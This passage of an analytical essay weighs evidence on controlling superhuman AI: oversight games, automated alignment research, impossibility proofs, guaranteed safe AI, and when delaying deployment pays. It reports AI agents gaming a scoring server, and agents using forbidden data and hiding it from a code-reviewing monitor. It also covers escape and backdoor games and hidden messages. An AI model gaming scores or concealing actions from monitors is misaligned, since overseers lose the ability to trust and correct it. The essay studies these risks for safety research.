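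1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and with a 400-point disadvantage it is about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then worked out how these ratings rise with general ability, which they measured by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They used this to estimate the chance that a plan to oversee AI in steps would succeed. In this plan, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

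Suppose the overseer's role is easier, giving it a 400-point rating advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to the rating in either role. People want to oversee a model 400 points above the one they trust. In one step, the chance of success is 50%. In two steps of 200 points, it is 76% per step and 58% overall. In four steps of 100 points, it rises to 85% per step but falls to 52% overall, because there are more steps that can fail.

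For the real games, these are the estimated chances of success across a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps:

| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a harmful flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

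The estimates fall further when the overseen AI is even stronger. Debate only looks better than the other games because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while an overseer who played the other games at random would almost always lose.

Extra ability helped the overseer more than the opponent in three of the games, and only in the code game did it help the opponent more. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more than its opponent from extra ability.

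The figures come from curves fitted to single games, and nobody ran the full series of steps, so 9.4% is not an estimate of the chance that people could control a more capable AI. The opponents were role-playing, and an AI that can describe an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out. Many of the planted flaws would have been obvious to a person. These differences could make the real task easier or harder than the games. The calculation also treats each step as independent, which may be too optimistic because an overseer could well pass its blind spots on to the model it helps to train.

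The paper adds that people would have to keep control through repeated rounds of oversight, so one success isn't enough. If each round had a 10% chance of failing permanently, they would more likely than not have lost control by the seventh.

### Handing the research to AI

AI may be able to help people find better methods of oversight. Anthropic argues that as AI begins to build itself, it is becoming more important to automate alignment research (research on making AI do what its makers intend) so that safety work can keep pace.

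In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents worked on weak-to-strong training. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student had about 4 billion. According to Anthropic, two of its researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents, which The Decoder describes as nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 97% after five more days. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

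According to The Decoder's headline, "the results vanished in production", meaning in real use, so a PGR of 97% may not be typical. If it were, the weakness of the teacher would hardly matter. The agents also had a server that scored their attempts, which was possible only because somebody knew the correct answers. Anthropic found that the agents sometimes gamed the score in ways it hadn't anticipated. The company says that automated research is already practical for problems whose outcomes can be graded. It says a general solution to weak-to-strong training would make the other problems practical too, but no such solution exists yet.

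In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the broader job of reducing ten known faults in small models, such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents designed training methods, tried them out and kept improving the ones that scored well on public tests, without making the model much worse at other things. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

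The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers made proposals. The comparison favored the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours and couldn't test and revise an idea, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't present it as a fair contest.

The study bears only indirectly on overseeing stronger systems. The agents ran on one of Anthropic's most capable models, and most of the models they repaired had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, so a stronger model was correcting weaker ones. Chen and colleagues used existing tests to check whether a repair had worked. They contrast these faults with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight.

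In their one attempt with a much more capable model, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After only about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on the same ten faults. The researchers caution that this doesn't show the model was well aligned overall.

The agents also needed oversight, so another copy of Opus 4.8 read their code before it ran. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. That figure doesn't include any cheating that went undetected. Some agents had used forbidden data and concealed it to get past the check.

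*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how such a program could fail even if no agent sabotaged it. Much alignment research depends on judgments that no test can settle. Agents could make systematic mistakes in those judgments that neither they nor the people reading their work would spot. Developers would then build the next model, wrongly confident that it was safe.

### What each side can extrapolate

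An optimist can make a good case from these results. Students nearly always beat their teachers, and simple changes to the training sometimes raised the PGR from 25% to nearly 80%. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, so some results improve as AI becomes more capable. People could also start with a system slightly more capable than themselves, rather than a vastly superior one, and use it to help oversee the next.

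A pessimist can accept all of that and still expect oversight to fail. The students did worst at learning people's preferences, which is the task most like real oversight, and in the games the overseer's chances fell as the gap grew. Average accuracy may also be a poor guide to safety. A judge who is right 88% of the time is very useful for questions about a story, but an AI that trains against that judge may get better at finding the 12% of cases the judge gets wrong. Burns and colleagues leave testing their methods against that kind of pressure to future work.

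Most of the strong models weren't resisting oversight, either. A debater defending the wrong answer does try to mislead the judge, but only because the experimenters assigned it that answer, and it faces an opponent whose job is to expose it. The clearest exception is the set of games that Engels and colleagues ran, in which the opponents had instructions to defeat the overseer. The estimated success rates for oversight in those games were very low. The games differ from the other experiments in too many ways for the low rates to be attributed to resistance alone, but they give no reason to think that resistance makes little difference.

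The optimist has the better evidence when the overseer is only slightly weaker than the AI. The experiments show that a stronger system can still outperform the weaker one overseeing it, which makes it more plausible that people could get good work out of AI slightly more capable than themselves. In the earlier calculation, this justifies a higher probability that a good record carries over to the first superhuman systems than to much more capable later ones.

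When the gap between overseer and AI was large, almost all the successes depended on having correct answers to check against, which people would lack. The optimist's best reply is that researchers can develop a method on questions they can check and then use it on those they can't, much as a medical student practices on cases with a known diagnosis. That works if the method succeeds for the same reasons in both settings, and so far nobody has shown that it does.

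Burns and colleagues suggest a useful experiment in which third-graders supervise the strongest models available. Children make human mistakes, which a model trained on human writing may be able to predict very well. An optimist should expect the model to give the best answers it can, while a pessimist should expect it to learn to answer as the children would, mistakes included.

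## Proofs that control is possible or impossible

A mathematical proof, unlike an experiment, can cover AI systems that nobody has built. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that controlling superhuman AI is impossible, while others have tried to work out how to build AI that comes with a proof of its safety.

### Complete safety as the standard

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy points out that nobody has proved control possible, and he also argues that full control is impossible. He chooses the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could solve that could also solve the easier versions. But even if the hardest version has no solution, people might still be able to control the first superhuman systems.

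Yampolskiy's main argument is a dilemma, which he illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The most literal car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. A more sensible one pulls over at the first safe place. A third guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to one. A fourth stops at a gym without being told to, because it thinks the passenger could use a workout. The more the car relies on its own judgment of what is good for the passenger, the less the passenger decides. He concludes that people can keep control and give foolish or malicious orders, or hand control to the AI, but neither option gives them both control and safety.

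The dilemma holds only if control is all or nothing. The car that pulls over at the first safe place uses some judgment but still stops when told to, so it is under control by the modest standard used in this debate. A passenger with bad intentions is also dangerous, but that is a different problem from a car that won't stop.

Yampolskiy also quotes a supposed theorem that nobody can control all advanced AI everywhere. Even if someone built an AI and proved it safe, someone else could remove the safety features and distribute the altered copy too widely for anyone to recall it. This is a good reason to think one safe design wouldn't be enough. But it doesn't show that the original design is unsafe, and it relies on nobody stopping the copy from spreading, an assumption that can't be proved mathematically.

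Yampolskiy says the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", not "100% Safe AI", and he thinks "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human survival is at stake. Hardly any technology meets this standard. His example of an AI that does is a tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify from its source code. Bridges don't meet it. According to figures cited in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, and people are right to drive over bridges despite the remaining risk.

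Yampolskiy could reply that people can rebuild a bridge but can't recover from extinction. That difference justifies demanding a much lower risk than we demand for bridges, but it doesn't justify treating every risk above zero as equally unacceptable, because a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is far better than a one-in-ten chance.

The way risk accumulates over time supports his position better. If an AI has a 1% chance of escaping control each year, its chance of escaping within a century is 63%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, the chance over a century is about 1%. The yearly risk therefore has to be very low for control to last, but it doesn't have to be zero.

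### A program that checks for harm

The best-known impossibility proof is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021). It relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. Roughly, if such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

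Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm:

1. Suppose there were a program, Harm, that could examine any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T with any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, sealed off from the world so that this part can't hurt anyone. Then it does something that harms people.
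3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful part only if T stops. So it harms people if T stops, and is harmless if T runs forever.
4. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm can't exist.

For example, T might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians spent more than 250 years trying to settle whether such a number exists. Anyone who could tell whether this version of HaltHarm was dangerous would also have known whether there is such a number.

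Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a superintelligence whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This would require a program like Harm, so they conclude that containment is impossible. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program.

The proof is valid, but it makes no use of the superintelligence's intelligence. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, if it has enough memory, so nobody can write a perfect harm-checker for laptops either. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any proof that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, and are still confident that it won't. They say it isn't obvious that the same confidence would be justified for superintelligence. That is fair, but the reason for doubt is then that a superintelligence would be clever and unfamiliar, and the theorem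 doesn't strengthen that reason.

### Proofs about particular programs

The main reply to the theorem is that it only rules out a procedure that works for every program. Engineers can choose to build a program whose safety they can prove, just as anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless.

Alfonseca and colleagues' own comparison to "busy beavers" supports this reply. These are tiny abstract computers that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, and no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine is one. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 five-state machines would run forever but couldn't prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration settled every remaining five-state machine and had a computer check the proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but that didn't prevent a proof for any of those machines. However, a large group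 needed about two years to settle machines with only five states, which supports Alfonseca and colleagues' view that a superintelligence would be very hard to analyze.

A checker can also be safe without being right about every program, if it blocks any program it can't prove harmless. The theorem implies that it will block some harmless programs, so people will lose some useful software. Such a checker fails Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment only because the definition requires that every harmless program be allowed to run.

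They answer that proofs work only for highly restricted programs, while an AI that could help with epidemics or poverty would need the state of the whole world as its input. They may well be right that nobody can prove such a system safe, but that is a judgment about engineering and doesn't follow from the halting problem.

A preprint by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the impossibility claim to AI that rewrites itself. He accepts that people could in principle verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, though this might take an impractical amount of work. But he argues that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He says a second AI as supervisor wouldn't help, because someone would have to verify the supervisor too. He concludes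 that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it does.

That conclusion goes too far as a claim about every individual system. A program could rewrite itself every morning to display a different greeting from an approved list. Its behavior would keep changing, yet it would be easy to prove that it will never display anything outside the list. Similarly, developers could let an AI change itself only after a simple checker had verified a proof that the new version was safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses measures of this kind and says that each sacrifices some generality, speed or exactness. It is much more plausible that safety requires such sacrifices than that it is impossible.

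### Guaranteed safe AI

Being free to choose a provably safe program is valuable only if some such program is also useful. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of designs meant to be both, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
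- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI runs an electricity grid. The world model describes how power flows through the network, and the specification limits the load on each line. The verifier lets the AI's plan through only if there is a proof that no line will exceed its limit, so nobody needs to understand how the AI arrived at the plan.

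Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim in *Provably safe systems* that building AI to meet proven requirements is the only way to guarantee control. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that "provable" should mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, not that the argument would convince a judge.

A proof is about a model, and it applies to the world only as far as the model is right. Andrew Dickson gives an example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, to make sure bugs wouldn't cause a failure. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the code would leave about 80% of the risk.

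Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models can be wrong and want the guarantee to take this into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps according to the model will be safe in reality with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this guarantees at least 99.9% safety over 1,000 steps, but only about 37% over a million steps. A guarantee of 99.9% over a million steps would need an ε of about one in a billion and good evidence that the model was that accurate. Butler and Finelli found it impractical to confirm a failure rate that low by testing flight computers. A proof can greatly reduce the testing needed, but its assumptions still need evidence.

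Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. That is plausible, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people can't check.

Dickson doubts that anyone could model the most serious threats. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, he says, scientists would have to simulate a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Nora Ammann, who helped write the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a safe model can be inexact as long as it errs on the side of caution. Scientists could check whether any protein in the virus would let it enter a human cell, and reject the virus if one might. This test would also rule out some helpful gene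 therapies, but it is far less work than simulating a body.

This is a good answer for viruses, if scientists can do the check reliably, but it's less convincing for control. A commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anyone would make a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. If an AI could talk its guards into letting it out, as Hinton fears, a model that didn't include the guards would miss the danger. A model cautious enough to allow for any human response might rule out nearly everything the AI could say.

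Ammann proposes limiting what the AI can say. If there is a proof that an answer is the only correct one, the AI can give that answer or decline, but it can't choose wording that hides a message. This could work for a mathematical problem with a single answer, but it would hardly work for advice on how to run a country.

The safety specification is a separate difficulty, because a proof of the wrong property doesn't help. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Requiring the AI never to give advice it believes is harmful would avoid some of these problems, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to find out what the AI believes.

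In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he calls the agenda "vaporware" and says he would love to see a demonstration. Ammann admits that the approach isn't suited to chatbots and isn't a general solution to AI risk. She thinks it fits areas that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains. It also isn't meant for an AI that can discover and exploit new physics, so even if it worked, it would not cover every superhuman AI.

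### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, runs the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. Its program was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained that general AI models had improved so quickly that it no longer made sense to pay for specialized ones. By May 2026 the program had moved £18 million from training AI to building better tools for proofs. In the program's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. The program now starts with cybersecurity.

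An American military research program took software components with proofs of important security properties and tested them on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. One component was seL4, an operating system core that other researchers had already verified. Expert attackers spent a long time trying to break into these systems but failed to breach the verified parts. This is the clearest evidence that engineers can prove useful things about particular programs despite the halting problem. But the work needed for a proof has tended to grow quickly with the size of the software, so proofs about large systems have been rare.

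AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI succeeded in 82% of attempts to write code and prove it correct in the programming language Dafny, but in only 27% of attempts in Lean. He wants people to use AI to write verified programs and then run the programs instead of the AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that it can replace AI at the things AI does best.

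Better proofs would help with containment, because software with fewer holes is harder to break out of. But nobody has produced a specification of "stays under control" for a general-purpose AI, or a world model good enough to check one against. The revised ARIA plan lists the alignment and reliability of the AI agents that help with the proofs as an open question. A small, trusted program can check a proof even if an untrustworthy AI wrote it, but people still have to make sure that it proves the property they want.

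### What a missing proof is worth

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" meaning that someone has proved a thing impossible from stated assumptions and "impossible" meaning just "I can't see any way to do that." Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem is of the first kind, but it rules out only a perfect checker for all programs. Nobody has proved whether people can keep a particular superhuman AI under control in the modest sense.

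A lack of proof doesn't settle a question in either direction. Four colors have always been enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring countries match, but nobody proved it until 1976. It has also always been impossible to divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, though nobody proved this until 1837.

Christiano, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, says that researchers usually solve a cleanly stated problem about algorithms within ten years or prove that it can't be solved. Early failures are therefore weak evidence either way about whether a problem can be solved. Controlling superhuman AI involves people, institutions and a world that nobody can fully describe, so it isn't a cleanly stated problem, and decades could pass without a proof that control is possible or impossible.

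Even a valid impossibility proof rules out only the methods it describes. No method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts, but a method credited to Archimedes does so exactly with two marks on the ruler. AI developers can likewise avoid the halting problem by using a checker that sometimes rejects harmless programs. Engineers will need evidence as well as proofs to judge whether an AI that passes such a checker would still be worth building.

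## Which side should bear the burden of proof

Anyone who asserts that AI will kill everyone should give reasons, and so should anyone who asserts that AI will be safe. Stronger claims need stronger reasons. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) claims only that people should allow at least a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. The commenter fergusq objects that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That would be a fair reply to someone who predicted that superintelligence was about to arrive, but Chappell stresses that he is claiming only a credible chance. Fergusq should also give reasons for thinking that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any given decade.

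The burden of proof on an action depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so both sides could give good reasons and still disagree about what to do. For example, two people might both put the risk at 2%, but one would go ahead because they think a needless delay would be a tragedy, while the other would wait because they think it would only be a nuisance.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a developer could launch a superhuman AI now or a year from now. Let D be the cost of the delay, such as cures and economic growth that come a year late. Let L be the cost of a catastrophe, and r the amount by which the delay lowers its probability. On average, waiting saves r × L, so it pays when:

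r × L > D

If a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a delay, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would do only 10 times as much harm, the threshold is 10 points. A delay that cut the risk from 5% to 4% would be well worth it in the first case but not in the second.

The total risk doesn't appear in the rule, only the amount by which waiting would lower it:

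| Risk if launched now | Risk after the delay | r | If L = 1,000D | If L = 10D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Don't wait | Don't wait |
| 40% | 25% | 15 points | Wait | Wait |
| 5% | 4% | 1 point | Wait | Don't wait |
| 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.04 points | Don't wait | Don't wait |

The rule only compares launching now with launching later, so the first row doesn't mean that anyone should launch an AI with a 50% chance of disaster just because the odds won't improve. Someone facing that row should ask whether to launch at all. Never launching removes all 50 points of risk, but it also gives up all the benefits the AI would have brought.

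When nobody can measure r, the ratio of L to D can help decide who should bear the burden of proof. If the ratio is 1,000 to 1, a builder who doesn't want to wait has to show that another year of work would lower the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is hard to establish. If the ratio is 10 to 1, the person who wants the delay has to show that it would lower the risk by more than 10 percentage points, which is also hard.

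Someone might object that extinction is infinitely bad, so any r above zero would justify waiting, forever if necessary. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Bengio answers that the losses don't have to be infinite for the argument to work and that the probabilities aren't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. He adds that such opinions alone aren't enough to drive policy. Even infinite losses wouldn't settle the matter, because humanity could also die out from some other cause while it waited.

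### What a delay can buy

Fergusq has a better objection to Chappell. Nobody can research the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, the commenter says, so a ban on AI research could never be lifted. Dean Ball's view that people have to build much of a superintelligence to test it supports this objection. If nothing can be learned without building, r is close to zero and the case for waiting fails, however large L is.

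That seems too pessimistic about research on weaker systems. Researchers have already learned from the experiments with weak overseers, for example, that a persuasive single adviser can mislead a judge whom a debate would have helped. Such a finding probably reduces the risk, though it is hard to say by how many points. A delay could also allow time to build better institutions. Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up. But a year's delay would achieve nothing if nobody did the research or negotiated the treaty during it.

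The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how long to wait in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In his basic model, the risk of a catastrophe at launch falls steadily as safety research advances, while people keep dying of other causes. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, so it is usually better to launch early. The longest delays come in between. (In the extreme case of a very high risk that research hardly lowers, the model says never to launch.)

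Bostrom also considers it plausible that people learn most from studying the actual system. He expects a "safety windfall" once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. So even if Ball is right, waiting can make sense at some stage.

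Bostrom's model is weak here because it puts the danger at launch, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. If a superhuman system could escape while researchers were studying it, they would have to subtract that risk from whatever they gained by having the system.

Tests help in Bostrom's model, but they are crude. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so it usually passes. The tests can expose a very dangerous system, because it fails repeatedly, but they barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is therefore to launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they don't, rather than on a fixed date. Bostrom says the value of this policy depends on whether the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

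### Why builders might owe the proof

People who wait a year to launch an AI can still launch it if it turns out to be safe, but if they launch it now and it turns out to be dangerous, they may never get to choose again. Anything they learn by waiting is useful only while they can still act on it. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2023) cites a result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are partly irreversible.

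Delay can also do irreversible harm. A patient who dies this year can't take a cure that arrives next year, and Bostrom warns that a short pause could become a permanent ban. Still, extinction would kill everyone, whereas most patients would survive a one-year pause.

Builders would also be taking the risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The comparison fits in that the patient is in danger whatever the surgeon does. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and here there are more than eight billion patients, who don't all want the same thing. As Bostrom says, an old or sick person has more reason to hurry than a healthy young one. People who would die during a delay haven't consented to the delay either, so the lack of consent isn't a decisive argument for waiting, but it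 is a better argument for letting someone other than the builders decide.

Companies have a further reason to hurry, because other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Bengio compares this to fossil fuels and to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Suppose launching a year early would be worth $2 trillion to the world, of which the company would keep $200 billion, but would raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The catastrophe would cost the world $1,000 trillion, but the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth. The company would gain $200 billion against an expected loss of $10 billion, so it launches. The world would gain $2 trillion against an expected loss of $10 trillion, so it would be better off if the company waited.

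The people who run the company would also die in an extinction, but that may not make them careful enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take riskier gambles than would make sense for humanity.

Finally, developers can find out things that others can't. They have the model, the training records and the results of internal tests, and they choose which tests to run. An outsider would have to prove that an unreleased model was dangerous without access to it. This is a strong reason to make developers produce the evidence, but it does little to justify letting them judge it, since they profit from a favorable verdict. The argument also has limits, because no developer has evidence about a superhuman AI that nobody has built yet.

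Even if builders bear the burden of proof, someone has to decide how much they must prove. Requiring certainty would stop them forever. The waiting rule is a more sensible standard. It says builders should wait another year if the work done in that year would lower the risk by more than D ÷ L.

Chappell argues for less than this. He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautionary measures, but doesn't specify which measures. Cheap ones are easy to justify. A research program that costs a thousandth as much as a year's delay needs to lower the risk by only a thousandth as much to be as worthwhile. Fergusq replies that companies, universities and governments already spend a great deal on the problem. This hardly shows that the existing work was unnecessary, though it may be a good reason to spend additional money elsewhere.

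### Precaution and the risks of precaution

The precautionary principle is roughly the idea that people should act against a possible harm before science has established it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) quotes two very different versions in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, a meeting of scientists, officials and activists went further and issued the Wingspread Declaration, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

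Much like the symmetry objection, the Rio version rules out one excuse for doing nothing but leaves open how much to do. Sunstein's main target is the strong version, and his argument against it is a symmetry objection to precaution. He rejects it because "it leads in no direction at all", since every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If builders had to prove that superhuman AI was safe, the people who wanted to stop them would have to prove that stopping was safe, despite the diseases it might leave uncured and the wars it might fail to prevent, and neither side could do so.

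Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain, they imagine nature is kind, and they picture a terrible outcome without asking how likely it is. Some of this probably affects the AI debate. For example, it is easier to picture the people an AI might kill than the people a delayed cure would have saved. But he also says people worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They may therefore worry less about an AI catastrophe because nobody can remember one, although films such as *The Terminator* could make one easier to imagine.

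His objection doesn't work against people who compare the risks on both sides. He himself accepts that it makes sense to spend a lot to prevent a small chance of disaster, as governments do against terrorism. Bengio appeals to the precautionary principle, but he also says that any rational decision has to weigh the pros and cons. The waiting rule does this too, as long as r is the net reduction in risk. Suppose a pause would lower the risk by 2 points through better research but raise it by 3 because the work would move to a less careful developer. Then r is −1, and the pause would be a mistake even if it had no other drawbacks.

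Max More, a philosopher who writes in favor of technological progress, proposed a rival to the precautionary principle in 2004 and 2005. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) holds that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that the burden of proof belongs to those who want to restrict it. It recommends dealing with known threats before hypothetical ones, treating natural and technological risks alike, and counting the benefits lost through a restriction as carefully as the harms prevented. It allows restrictions only when the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and it gives less weight to harms people could adapt to. It also calls for a date to review each decision, which would be a useful addition to any pause.

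Much of this is sensible, and it's probably the better default for most inventions. Inventors learn a great deal by trying things, and people can usually repair the damage or pay for it. Similarly, More prefers the common law to precaution because it holds people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was.

Those reasons mostly don't apply when the possible harm is human extinction, because nobody would survive to adapt or sue. Even a lesser catastrophe could cost far more than the company responsible could pay. *The Proactionary Principle* gives priority to irreversible effects over temporary ones, so More's own criteria somewhat support caution here.

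His preference for known threats is harder to answer. If nobody has observed superhuman AI, the danger from it is hypothetical, and under his principle it gets lower priority than cancer and malaria. But the benefits of superhuman AI are hypothetical for the same reason, so a proactionary who counts the cures it might discover should also accept indirect evidence of its dangers.

### Deaths and growth forgone

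Jones tries to put a price on that trade. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. (He calls the risk figures "completely made up".) Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, which is roughly six times what the average person spends in a year. In his model, people should keep using the AI as long as:

yearly growth ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life, in years of spending

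Here the left side is 10 and the right side is 6, so they should start. As they grow richer, each year of life becomes more valuable, which raises the right side, and they should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should continue for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer but would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the value of extra money falls faster, so that even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount of well-being, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side is only 5, so they shouldn't start.

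In a second version, the whole risk comes at once. These are the highest chances of extinction that Jones's model would accept:

| How fast extra money loses its value | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column explains much of the disagreement about AI. Once people are rich, more money adds little, so they shouldn't risk their lives for it. Longer life is different, because they would be risking years of life to gain more of them. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly growth should tolerate very little risk of extinction, while someone who expects it to double the human lifespan might tolerate quite a lot.

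Bengio disagrees, saying that doubling life expectancy quickly wouldn't be worth much if it came with a risk that everyone dies or loses their freedom. Under Jones's model, a risk of more than 25% would be acceptable for the same gain. But Jones's table compares using the AI now with never using it, while Bengio wants to slow down, find the cure for cancer a bit later and use the time to control the risks. A 20% risk is below Jones's 29% limit, but if three more years of research would bring it down to 5%, waiting could easily be better. Jones acknowledges this, saying that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk any further and to apply his limits then. Tom Houlden extended the model to allow for pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma’*. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and said that, in the corrected version, pausing is the better choice in some cases.

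Bostrom counts lives instead of money. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of diseases that he thinks superintelligence could cure. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, they might live another 1,400, because everyone could have the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy as long as:

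(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also treats one person's 1,400 years as being as good as 35 people's 40 years, although few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double the time they had left. Bostrom adjusts for this in later versions, which generally recommend longer waits, though most of his delays are still short.

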